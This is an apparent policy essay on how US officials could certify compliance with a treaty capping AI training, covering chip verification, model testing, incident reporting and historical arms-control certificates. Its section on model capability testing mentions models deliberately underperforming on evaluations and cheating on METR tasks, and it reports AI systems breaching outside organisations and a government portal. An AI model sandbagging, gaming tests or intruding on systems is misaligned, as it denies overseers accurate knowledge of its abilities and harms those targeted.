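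Certifying that declared sites hosted no large training run requires checking how operators used their chips. One method is to calculate how much computing the chips could have done, subtract the work that inspectors can confirm, and see whether the remainder is too small for a banned run. The subtraction is difficult because reported and actual computing can differ. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator reports a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory. To an inspector, the extra operations could be innocent or could conceal a second run half the size of the first.

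Inspectors could confirm reported work by rerunning parts of it in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, but building one would be hard. Monitoring power use alone would be easy to evade, because a government could make training look like ordinary use of a model by slowing the training by 20 percent. That delay would be minor compared with the benefit of a secret lead.

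Limiting the connections between chips looks more practical. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas answering text questions requires far less data to move between machines. Operators could divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the network equipment and watch it with cameras without seeing the operator's code. An official could then certify that nobody had connected the chips in a way that allowed efficient large-scale training.

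Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon. But slow connections could also prevent permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video, and researchers may find ways to train large models over slower links. A site that lawfully trained models just below the limit would probably need faster connections, so inspectors would have to check its training runs another way.

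Officials would find it harder to certify that there are no hidden sites. Satellites can find large buildings with heavy cooling, but probably cannot tell AI data centres from other data centres. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings could work if a violation required more than 50,000 chips in one place, but would be less reliable than tracking chips from the factory. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several locations, so a government might be able to spread a banned training run over many sites of about 5,000 chips each.

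Inspectors who concentrate on declared sites can miss secret work, as they did in Iraq. The secret programme that led to the Additional Protocol ran in buildings next to nuclear facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. Baker reports that the negotiators who designed the inspections had apparently expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities.

An official could therefore certify that American intelligence agencies would probably detect a site with more than a stated number of chips within a stated number of months, and that they had found none. He should not certify flatly that no hidden site exists. Obama's certificate for New START likewise covered the ability to monitor Russia. Senators could question the stated numbers, and would notice if the agencies became less confident from one year to the next.

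### Certifying what a model cannot do

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find the ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Scher and Thiergart explain that evaluators may have too little time or access, or may not know a technique that someone discovers later. The developer may limit the model's performance during the test, and some models may underperform deliberately. They warn that it may be impossible to show that evaluators have found everything a sufficiently advanced system can do.

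Evaluators also have to know that they tested the right model, because developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Software can compute a short fingerprint of the model's weights and code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters either. If the hash from the test matches the hash of the model in use, inspectors know that the two models are the same, provided they trust the hardware that computed the hashes. This check does not improve the test itself.

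Results published in June 2026 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, show how large the uncertainty can be. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

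If a treaty had banned models with a time horizon of more than 40 hours, about a working week, an official could have cited the lower figure to certify compliance or the higher one to accuse the developer of a violation. The official would not have had to invent anything, because the treaty would have left the choice of scoring rule open. A drafter could prevent this by specifying the rule, but choosing it would be difficult. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats on work it could do honestly may look weaker than it is. If cheating counts as success, a model may appear able to do work that it cannot.

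METR did not regard the June figures as robust and did not design its measure for a treaty. A narrower test, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer system, might give steadier results. Even then, it would be safer for an official to certify only the facts of the test: which team tested which model, how long the team spent, how it treated cheating and what the model scored. Senators and outside experts could then judge how dangerous the model was.

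Secret research is even harder to rule out. Work on a better training algorithm may begin with a few people and modest experiments, and the written algorithm takes up almost no space. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to verify restrictions on research, on the view that detailed proposals would make discussion of agreements more concrete. Large experiments use enough chips to appear in compute records, but to detect smaller ones, inspectors would depend mainly on people who knew about the work and were willing to talk.

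The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of relying on people alone to reveal violations. It has no formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while belonging to it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the outside world learned of the programme from defectors. An American official who certified each year that the Soviet Union was doing no banned research would have been wrong each time until a defector revealed the programme. For AI research, an official could honestly certify that a reporting channel for whistleblowers was open, or that investigators had interviewed a certain number of staff, but could not infer from either that no banned work had taken place.

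### Certificates signed before the facts are known

Two cases in 2026 show that companies can take months to discover or disclose what their AI systems have done. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during security evaluations as early as April. OpenAI learned in August of a June intrusion into an Australian government portal and reported it in September.

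Suppose the United States had agreed to tell China about serious AI incidents, and the President had certified on 15 July that it had reported all of them. On that date, Anthropic had not yet disclosed its breaches, and OpenAI did not know about the Australian intrusion. If both cases counted as serious, the certificate would have been false, even if the President had asked every company and believed the answers.

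A certificate signed on 31 August would have been false for a different reason, because by then OpenAI knew about the intrusion but had not reported it. A law requiring companies to report within a few days could have fixed that. No reporting deadline would have helped in July, because OpenAI did not yet know about the intrusion. Finding such incidents sooner would take better monitoring by the companies themselves.

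Either certificate would still have had some value as a record of what officials had asked and what companies had told them by that date. But a Chinese official would have been wrong to treat it as proof that no other incidents had happened.

These delays matter less for hardware. A company may not notice for weeks that one of its AI agents has broken into a website, but it would almost certainly notice a training run that occupied thousands of its own chips for months. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre learns the result that day. The official may still find out about a training run late, but someone at the company will know and could tell an inspector.

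A certificate about incidents should therefore cover a period that ended some time earlier. If the President had certified in December 2026 that the government had reported every known incident from the first half of the year, he could have included both the April breaches and the June intrusion. He should also have to correct the certificate if another incident came to light. Certification of a limit on training could not wait that long, so a certificate about chips and training runs should describe the situation as of the last inspection and give its date.

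## Choosing who certifies and on what evidence

An official may misstate the facts in a certificate even when he has good evidence. If refusing to certify would end an agreement he supports or start a quarrel with an ally, he has a strong reason to sign. Signing will hurt him only later, and only if someone shows that he was wrong. Senators therefore learn something from a certificate only if the official would have refused to sign had the facts been different.

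Foreign aid offers the clearest evidence of how presidents behave in this position. In two cases from the 1980s, Congress made aid depend on a certificate about a government the President considered an important Cold War ally.

### Pakistan, 1985 to 1990

In July 1982 an American envoy told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistani efforts to buy nuclear weapons technology, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. But the United States was arming the rebels fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan and needed Pakistan's help to do so.

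Congress responded with the Pressler amendment, which Ronald Reagan signed on 8 August 1985. It allowed Pakistan to receive aid or military equipment only if the President certified in the same fiscal year that the country did "not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would "reduce significantly the risk" of its possessing one. Senator Larry Pressler reproduces the wording in his own account, published by Penguin.

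Both parts of the standard left the President room to certify. Under the first part, Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade and make every component of a bomb without possessing a device, as long as nobody assembled them. The second part was a prediction about the effects of aid, which nobody could disprove when the President signed.

Reagan certified in October 1986, although intelligence that his own officials considered reliable showed dramatic progress towards a weapon, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*. Officials had stronger evidence the next year, as declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) show. In July 1987 the United States arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy a special steel used in uranium centrifuges.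 In August a senior State Department official told Zia that, on American information, Pakistan had enriched uranium to above 90 percent, although Zia had promised Reagan to stop at 5 percent.

Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan to certify anyway. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, asked him to delay to keep pressure on Pakistan. On 17 December 1987, the day a jury convicted Pervez, Reagan told Congress he had "concluded that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device" (*Letter, President Reagan to Speaker of the House, Enclosing Presidential Determination*, 1987).

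He may have been right. Eurasia Review's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons*, a reprint of a congressional research report, says it is unclear when Pakistan first had a workable device. Adelman's recorded objection was to the certificate's timing. But the amendment required the certificate to cover possession, which was hard to establish, and not enrichment, about which American officials knew a great deal.

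George H. W. Bush continued the practice on 5 October 1989. His *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1989) certified both points in a single sentence and gave no evidence for either. A year later he declined to certify for the first time, and aid stopped on 1 October 1990 (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Pressler later told the Senate that the refusal had blocked delivery of 28 F-16 fighters (Congressional Record, 1995).

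When Bush refused to certify in 1990, he needed Pakistan less than before, because the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. But he had signed one certificate after they left, and the facts had probably changed by then as well. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that he had concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb, which would have made certifying harder to defend. The case cannot show whether the Soviet withdrawal or the evidence about the bomb mattered more.

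Deception only partly explains why Congress let the aid continue. Representative Stephen Solarz confronted Zia about weapons-grade enrichment in 1986, using American intelligence. In *Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in 1991, Pressler wrote that Congress had supported the President's aid requests every year. Many legislators wanted the aid to continue, and the certificate spared them a vote on whether to end it over Pakistan's nuclear programme. A more candid certificate might not have stopped the aid any sooner.

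### El Salvador, 1982 and 1983

In December 1981 Congress put conditions on military aid to El Salvador, whose government was fighting left-wing guerrillas. For the aid to continue, the President had to certify every 180 days, among other things, that the government was making a "concerted and significant effort" to respect human rights and was "achieving substantial control" over its armed forces.

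Reagan signed the first certificate on 28 January 1982. The day before, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had reported that Salvadoran soldiers had killed hundreds of villagers in and around El Mozote in December. Two American embassy officials set out to investigate two days after Reagan signed. They did not reach the village, and the embassy reported that it could neither prove nor disprove the accounts. A State Department official then told Congress that there was no evidence to confirm a systematic massacre. In 1992 forensic scientists dug up the remains of more than a hundred children at a single site in El Mozote.

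The wording let Reagan certify while soldiers were killing civilians, because a government can make an effort and fail, and can be "achieving" control for years without having it. Administration officials acknowledged serious abuses but argued that the number of political killings was falling. Reagan certified three more times, the last in July 1983. That November, after Congress had adjourned, he left a bill to extend the requirement unsigned, which kept it from becoming law.

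In the same month Congress tried a different kind of condition, withholding 30 percent of the year's military aid until a Salvadoran court reached a verdict in the case of guardsmen accused of murdering four American churchwomen in 1980. A jury convicted five of them in May 1984. The withheld aid was probably not the only cause of the convictions, since Vice-President Bush had flown to San Salvador the previous December to demand action against the death squads. But the condition left officials no room for interpretation, since the court had either reached a verdict or not.

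A verdict in one case is also little evidence of how an army treats everyone else. Conditions on AI would involve the same trade-off. An official could easily certify that China was "making a significant effort" to limit training. He would have less discretion if he had to certify that Chinese officials had admitted inspectors to every declared site, but senators would learn nothing from that about hidden sites.

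### How laboratory directors report on nuclear weapons

The United States no longer tests nuclear weapons, so it needs another way to find out whether they still work. Bill Clinton set up a yearly assessment in 1995, and Congress wrote it into law in 2002. It works as follows:

1. Scientists at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, examine each type of weapon for which their laboratory is responsible. They use component tests, experiments without a nuclear explosion, and computer models.
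2. Each director appoints a "red team", which includes experts from the other laboratories, to challenge the findings.
3. Each director reports in writing on whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether the country needs a nuclear test to resolve any problem. The report summarises what the red team found. The military commander responsible for the weapons makes a separate assessment.
4. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy pass these reports to the President. They may add comments but may not change the reports.
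5. The President forwards everything to Congress by 15 March with any comments of his own. If he misses the date, the directors and the commander must brief Congress themselves.

Supporters think this procedure produces more candid judgements than a President's certificate does. The directors answer a technical question within their expertise, and they know that rival scientists have checked the work. Reporting a fault also has no automatic consequence, because the President still decides whether to order a test. A director who reports one therefore risks less than Reagan would have by refusing to certify Pakistan.

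Critics point out that the directors have interests too, because their laboratories receive more money when weapons seem to need more work. For years planners assumed that the plutonium cores of warheads would last 45 to 60 years, which strengthened the case for a new factory. The laboratories' own research, which an independent group of scientists called JASON reviewed in 2006, put the life of most cores at a century or more. Advocates of testing worry instead that directors who depend on the Energy Department for funds will hesitate to say that a test is needed. As far as the public record shows, no director has ever said in these reports that a test is needed.

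Nobody outside the government can settle the argument, because most of the assessment is secret. The best evidence that it is candid is the procedure. The directors can take apart the weapons they assess, which gives them a great advantage over anyone certifying Chinese compliance with an AI treaty.

### Who certifies under the chip export bills

Two recent bills by Senator Jim Banks choose different certifiers for exports of AI chips. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced on 30 April, gives the task to the Commerce Department. At least 30 days before approving a sale of advanced chips to a buyer in China or another listed country, the department would have to send two congressional committees the licence application and certify that:

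- there are "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer does not support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations
- the sale will not harm the American defence industry or the supply of chips to American buyers
- the sale will not harm the American lead over that country in total computing power
- the sale will not harm national security.

The department would also have to supply the analysis behind each certificate and a technical assessment, including an alternative assessment by the Director of National Intelligence "if applicable". Bush sent Congress much less about Pakistan. But the first certificate would include a statement that the government has "no information" that the buyer supports military work, and the department could truthfully make that statement without having looked for any. A drafter could close this gap by requiring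 the department to list the agencies it asked and the records they searched.

Commerce also has an interest in the answer, because it would be certifying that its own government's policy was safe. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, explains that the Trump administration decided to allow some of these sales and to collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January would let Congress block a sale by resolution. The President could veto the resolution, though, and none of about 300 similar resolutions against arms sales has stopped one. Khawam thinks the more important scrutiny of arms sales happens earlier, when committee staff question officials in private before the formal notice.

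Under the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the exporter would certify instead. A chip company would have to state that it had first offered the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it could not "reasonably foresee" the sale causing one in the next twelve months. Commerce would have to refuse a licence to any company that did not certify.

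Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) objected that regulators could easily second-guess an honest forecast once the market had changed. It also called the definition of a backlog ambiguous, because it depends on what counts as a standard delivery time. The objection to the forecast is stronger, because Congress could remove the ambiguity about backlogs by setting a number of days, and a company knows its own order book better than any official does.

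Companies know much less about what happens to chips after a sale. A January 2026 Commerce Department rule requires exporters to attest that their Chinese customers screen users to keep the military out. Khawam cites the analysts Janet Egan and James Sanders, who found "significant verification challenges" in these attestations because buyers can move the chips after the chips arrive in China.

A certificate limited to what a company knows gives it little reason to find out more, as Nvidia's recent troubles illustrate. On 1 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that the company had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them to China, according to NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026). He also accepted that some chips had ended up there, as a congressman who was present recounted in The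 Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst and critic of the company, gave NPR his account of a private conversation in 2025 in which Nvidia's export control executives admitted that they had not read news reports about smugglers' methods. Export law partly corrects the weak incentive to investigate by treating wilful avoidance as knowledge.

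Neither bill was law on 4 December 2026. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Banks's office said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the administration put the act's core principles into the January chip rule.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has advanced further. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Banks secured its inclusion in the Senate's defence bill in July. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include it in the final defence bill with minimal changes. Both houses still had to pass that bill, and its text was not yet public, so the certificates may differ from those in the April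 version.

### Six possible certifiers for an AI agreement

A treaty limiting AI training would give Congress more certifiers to choose from, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre in the Commerce Department.

| Certifier | Access | Expertise | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Can call on every agency, but mostly sees summaries | Relies on others | Low, because he usually wants the agreement to survive | High: answers to voters and Congress |
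| Director of National Intelligence | Best on China, restricted at home | Strong on foreign programmes, weaker on AI engineering | Moderate: the President can dismiss him, but his agencies are used to recording dissent | To the intelligence committees, mostly in secret |
| Commerce Department | Export licences and company filings | Strong on chips and trade | Low, because it also promotes exports | Senior officials testify in public |
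| CAISI | American models, largely with developers' consent | Strong on testing models | Limited, because it is part of Commerce | Indirect, through Commerce |
| Outside auditors | Whatever a law or contract gives them | Varies by firm | Low if the developer chooses and pays them | Mainly through reputation and lawsuits |
| Developers | Complete for their own systems, none for their rivals' | Highest on their own models | None | Depends on penalties for false statements |

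The developers have the best access and expertise but the least independence, which is a reason to have them sign first and somebody else check. A developer could state how much computing power each of its large training runs used, and CAISI or an auditor could compare the statement with the data centre's records. State audit laws and the White House Accord already provide for outside auditors. For a treaty, a government office should assign the auditor and pay it from a fee on all developers, so that an auditor could not lose business by reporting a violation.

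CAISI would need protection from its own department. Commerce wants American AI companies to sell more, so a CAISI director who reported that one of them had broken the cap could expect pressure to soften the report. Congress could give the director a fixed term and the same right as the laboratory directors to have the report reach Congress unchanged.

The Director of National Intelligence is the best choice for statements about China, because CAISI and the auditors have no access to Chinese data centres unless the treaty provides it. But his agencies depend on the President for their budgets and leadership, and a President who had negotiated the treaty would not welcome a report that it was failing.

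There is a good argument for making the President sign something as well, because only he can decide whether to stay in a treaty after a violation, and voters can hold him responsible for that decision. If only subordinates signed, he could blame them when a certificate turned out to be false. Holding him accountable would still depend on Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming Democratic committee leaders promising to investigate AI companies and chip exports, but a Congress controlled by the President's own party may investigate much less.

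### Making a certificate harder to shade

Congress could start by separating technical findings from the policy decision. In Pakistan's case, a technical report could have stated how far the country had enriched uranium and which bomb parts it had made. Reagan could then have argued openly that the war in Afghanistan justified aid despite those facts. For an AI treaty, the Director of National Intelligence would report what intelligence agencies had found in China, and the President would say whether the United States should continue to observe the cap. The AI OVERWATCH Act only partly separates findings from decisions, because the same department makes the technical findings and certifies that a sale will not harm national security.

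Presidents of both parties have objected to laws that make their subordinates report to Congress without White House review, arguing that the Constitution puts the President in charge of the executive branch. The stockpile law largely avoids this objection by sending the directors' reports through the President, who can attach his disagreement but may not edit them. A resolution on an AI treaty could use the same procedure, including the rule that the directors brief Congress if the President misses the deadline for forwarding their reports.

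Technical findings should also come with stated levels of confidence. American intelligence agencies already use a scale in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, and they separately state how good their evidence is. A condition could require the same scale in every report on Chinese compliance. The numbers may look more precise than the evidence allows, but over several years senators could check how often events that officials rated "likely" had happened.

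Dissents need to reach the legislature with the main finding. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies produced an estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The classified estimate recorded a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which turned out to be right, but the version released to the public that week left it out. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require Commerce to send Congress an alternative assessment only "if applicable", which leaves room to argue about whether one exists. It would be safer to require each participating agency to state in writing whether it agreed, and to have the public version show how many did not.

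Some people who know that a certificate is wrong will have no official role in preparing it. Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst, helped get Pakistani buyers arrested in 1987. According to Dawn, he says officials running the covert war in Afghanistan then tried to get him fired. He moved to the Pentagon in 1989 and lost that job after objecting that officials had misled Congress about whether Pakistan's F-16s could carry nuclear weapons.

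A law protecting people who complain about a certificate should let them go directly to the congressional committees that receive it. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it back from Congress for weeks. If the Director certified Chinese compliance, he should not also control complaints about that certificate.

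The law would have to cover company staff as well, because they are the most likely to know about a hidden training run in the United States. Until 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Congress could make such agreements unenforceable against anyone who reports a suspected treaty violation, and could protect that person from trade secret lawsuits for showing confidential records to the committees.

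## Setting the consequences of a refused or false certificate

Unless legislators have already set the consequences, little happens when an honest official refuses to sign a certificate or a whistleblower tells Congress that one is false. The Senate attached no consequence to a missing certificate under New START, so nothing changed automatically in 2023 when the State Department could not certify Russian compliance. Congress has set firmer consequences in other laws, with mixed results.

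### From a report to the end of the obligation

The table lists six possible consequences, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Consequence | What happens if no certificate arrives | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The President explains in writing why he could not certify | The Senate alone |
| Consultation | The President meets senators, and perhaps the other government | The Senate alone |
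| Expedited vote | Congress votes quickly on a bill with a fixed text | Each house can speed up its own votes, but only a statute can change the law |
| Funding cut-off | Money stops for a named programme | Congress, by statute |
| Automatic penalty | Sanctions or export restrictions return without another vote | Congress, by statute |
| Lapse of the obligation | The agreement, or part of it, stops binding the United States | The two governments, in the treaty or by accepting a reservation |

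The Senate can require reports and consultation in its resolution of ratification because those requirements bind only the President. Cutting off funds or restoring sanctions takes a law, which the House must also pass.

Making the obligation lapse is harder still. If the Senate declared that the United States would stop observing a cap on AI training whenever the President could not certify Chinese compliance, this would change what the United States owed China, so China could treat the declaration as a reservation and reject it. International law lets one party suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other, but a missing certificate does not prove a breach, because the President might be unable to certify compliance only because American intelligence had become worse.

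Senators might prefer to decide each case as it arises, by reserving a right to end American participation through a later Senate resolution. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) almost certainly prevents this. Immigration officials had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his visa, but the law let either house of Congress reverse such a decision, and the House did so in 1975. The Court ruled for Chadha, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President.

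The Court recognised that the Constitution lets the Senate act alone when it consents to a treaty. A senator could argue that a right to vote again later is a term of that consent. But by the time of the later vote, the President would have ratified the treaty, and the Senate would be changing his legal duties without the House or his signature. No court has ruled on a treaty condition of this kind, but a drafter should assume such a condition would fail.

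Congress can still pass a law that automatically imposes a penalty if a certificate is missing, because both houses will have approved the penalty in advance. It can also make a permission, such as a licence to export chips, expire unless Congress renews it. If Congress instead waits to impose the penalty through an ordinary bill, the President can veto the bill.

### The Iran certificates

In May 2015, while Barack Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, the U.S. Congress passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*. Obama did not intend to submit the agreement as a treaty, so the act gave Congress a review it would not otherwise have had. The President had to send Congress any agreement within five days, along with the Secretary of State's assessment of how well the United States could verify it. In writing the assessment, the Secretary had to assume that Iran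 might use every method of concealment the agreement did not expressly prohibit. Congress could usefully require the same assumption in any assessment of an AI treaty.

The President could not relax sanctions during the review, which lasted 60 days for an agreement submitted that summer. After that, he could relax them unless Congress had enacted a resolution of disapproval. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on such a resolution, two fewer than needed, and the agreement took effect even though a majority of the Senate opposed it.

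The act then set a much faster timetable than New START's yearly certificate:

- The President had ten days to pass on credible information about a potentially significant breach.
- He had another 30 days to decide whether the breach was material and whether Iran had corrected it.
- Every 90 days he had to determine whether he could certify that Iran was fully implementing the agreement, had no uncorrected material breach and had done nothing that could significantly advance a weapons programme.
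- The same certificate had to state that suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's measures and vital to American national security.

The last requirement concerned the President's opinion of the bargain. Iran could meet every obligation and still fail it.

If the certificate did not arrive, Congress had 60 days to introduce a bill restoring sanctions and give it expedited treatment. The act fixed the bill's title and wording in advance and limited House debate to two hours. Only the majority and minority leaders of each house or, in the Senate, their designees could introduce the bill. Sanctions would return only if Congress passed the bill.

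Donald Trump certified twice in 2017, in April and July. The Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017) noted August press reports that he had told aides he might not certify again. On 3 October his Defense Secretary, James Mattis, told senators that staying in the agreement was in the national interest. Ten days later Trump refused to certify, saying the sanctions relief was not proportionate to what Iran had done. The head of the IAEA said the same day that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

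Loose wording had allowed Reagan to certify Pakistan despite worrying evidence. It also allowed Trump to refuse to certify Iran, although there was good evidence that Iran was complying, without accusing it of violating the agreement or producing intelligence that senators could question.

His refusal opened the 60-day period that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran Deal Decertification* (2017) described. Republicans controlled both houses, and their leaders could have brought the bill to a quick vote, but they did not, and the period ended in December with the sanctions still suspended. Some Republicans who had opposed the agreement in 2015 were reluctant to be responsible for ending it while Iran was complying and European allies wanted to keep it.

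Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions without needing Congress. The older sanctions laws had let the President waive them only for limited periods, and he stopped renewing the waivers. Before he refused to certify, the Congressional Research Service had pointed out that he had several ways to stop carrying out the agreement. A stricter certificate would have made his decision harder to defend in public, but it would not have kept him in the agreement.

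Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the limit on its stockpile of enriched uranium, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent, above the agreed limit of 3.67 percent.

The withdrawal also deprived the United States of a stronger remedy. Under a UN Security Council resolution, a participant in the agreement could complain of a serious breach, and the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so countries friendly to Iran could not block the sanctions' return. When the United States tried this in August 2020, most Council members replied that it had given up the right by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, used the procedure successfully in 2025.

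Under the Iran act, the same consequence followed whether the President found that Iran had cheated or simply disliked the agreement. A law on an AI treaty could treat these cases differently. If the President could not certify that China had admitted inspectors, the law might impose a penalty. If he certified that China was complying but no longer thought the agreement worthwhile, the law might require him only to explain why to Congress and propose changes to the agreement.

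### Two refusals in 2002

In the spring of 2002 George W. Bush's administration declined to certify two countries, and the different effects show how much a waiver matters.

North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme under international inspection in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors from an American-led consortium. Congress made the consortium's funding conditional on a certificate that North Korea was complying. Bush refused to certify, the first such refusal since the agreement began, but officials stressed that they were not accusing North Korea of a violation. He used a national security waiver to release about $95 million anyway. The oil shipments continued, and inspectors kept monitoring the frozen plutonium plants.

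The agreement collapsed later that year. In October American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium, and in November the consortium decided to stop the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted its plutonium reactor and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The United States had good reason to respond to the cheating, but its response also ended the plutonium freeze, which had been holding and which inspectors could verify.

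Russia's case concerned the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and destroy leftover Soviet weapons. The law required a yearly certificate that each recipient was committed to obeying its arms control agreements. The administration doubted that Russia was honest about its chemical and biological weapons, and would not certify. This law contained no waiver, so the government could not start new projects, and work such as security improvements at Russian nuclear storage sites stalled.

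Congress passed a temporary waiver in the summer, let it expire at the end of September and approved a three-year one late in the year. For several months, the United States had punished Russia for suspected secrecy about weapons by withholding help to secure its warheads. Russia lost some money, but the security of those warheads also mattered to Americans. Nothing suggests that the freeze made Russia more open about its biological programme.

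A waiver can also make a certificate meaningless. If the money is always paid even when the certificate is refused, the other government has no reason to fear a refusal, and the President has less reason to investigate. But without a waiver, a refused certificate may harm the wrong programme, as happened in Russia. Congress could allow a waiver for a fixed period, require the President to state in writing what went wrong, and let him renew it only with Congress's approval.

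### Penalties that leave the inspections in place

The strongest consequence in the table would be especially dangerous in a treaty limiting AI training. If the United States stopped observing the cap because its President could not certify Chinese compliance, China would stop too. Inspectors would leave both countries, and each government would have to assume that the other was training as fast as it could. This could happen even if China had committed only a minor violation, or none. An American President who wanted to escape the cap could bring it about by declining to sign the certificate.

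A severe penalty also makes the certificate less reliable, because it gives a President who values the treaty a stronger reason to sign regardless of the facts. A mild penalty makes it easier for him to be candid, but the other government then has less to lose by cheating. Congress cannot remove this problem, but it can reduce it by attaching different penalties to different failures.

The penalty should fall on a benefit that China values and the United States can withdraw without stopping inspections. If the treaty came with permission to buy certain American chips, for example, a law could suspend new export licences whenever China refused access to a declared data centre. The cap and the inspections would continue while the governments tried to settle the dispute. This approach works only if the agreement gives China such a benefit. China might respond by restricting something the United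 States needs, such as rare earth minerals, so the President would need a limited power to waive the suspension.

Some supporters of strict conditions would object that a country determined to cheat would gladly give up a few shipments of chips for a lead in AI. That is probably true of a country that deliberately plans to break the cap. In that case, a modest penalty would mostly give time to investigate, and the United States would have to consider leaving the treaty. But many disputes would be smaller, such as a late declaration or a refusal to let an inspector photograph a cable, and ending the treaty over them would make no sense.

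### Challenging a certificate in court

Courts are unlikely to correct a false certificate, but the leading case is more favorable to challengers than its result suggests. *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) concerned laws that required the Secretary of Commerce to certify any country whose nationals were fishing in ways that would "diminish the effectiveness" of the international whaling convention. Once he certified a country, the government had to cut its fishing quota in American waters by at least half.

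Japanese whalers kept hunting sperm whales after the International Whaling Commission set the quota at zero. In 1984 the Secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, agreed not to certify Japan if it promised to end commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups sued, and two lower courts ordered him to certify Japan. The Supreme Court reversed them 5–4. The majority reasoned that Congress had not defined "diminish the effectiveness" or said that every quota breach qualified, so Baldrige could reasonably conclude that Japan's promise would do more for the convention than a penalty.

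Baldrige's bargain shows that an automatic penalty can win concessions before anyone applies it. Japan made its promise partly because it would have lost valuable fishing if certified. But Baldrige could make the offer only because the trigger was vague. Drafters should leave the executive some discretion if they want it to bargain with the penalty. If they want the penalty to follow every violation, they should define the trigger by something countable, such as a refused inspection.

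The conservation groups did win two preliminary points. The Japanese industry groups on the government's side argued that the case raised a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. The Court disagreed because judges ordinarily interpret statutes, even when the answer affects foreign relations. It also accepted that the conservation groups had standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury, because their members watched and studied whales.

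A suitable plaintiff would be harder to find for a false certificate about AI. A hidden Chinese training run might endanger everybody, but American courts generally refuse to hear suits over harms that the whole public shares. An American developer that had given up a profitable training run because of the cap would have a better claim, but it would still have to show that the false certificate caused its loss and that a ruling would remedy it. Members of Congress would probably fail, since the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual legislators could not sue over a general loss of legislative power.

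A plaintiff with standing would then have to persuade a judge to decide whether China was complying. Judges are much less used to doing this than to interpreting statutes, and most of the evidence would be secret. The President's own certificates are also harder to challenge than those the law assigns to a cabinet secretary, because the Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that judges may not review how a President uses discretion that a statute gives him.

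Litigation can also take years, during which a developer could train several generations of models. After Reagan refused to sign the 1983 bill extending the certificates on El Salvador, members of the House sued, arguing that it had become law anyway. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1987 because the bill would already have expired under its own terms.

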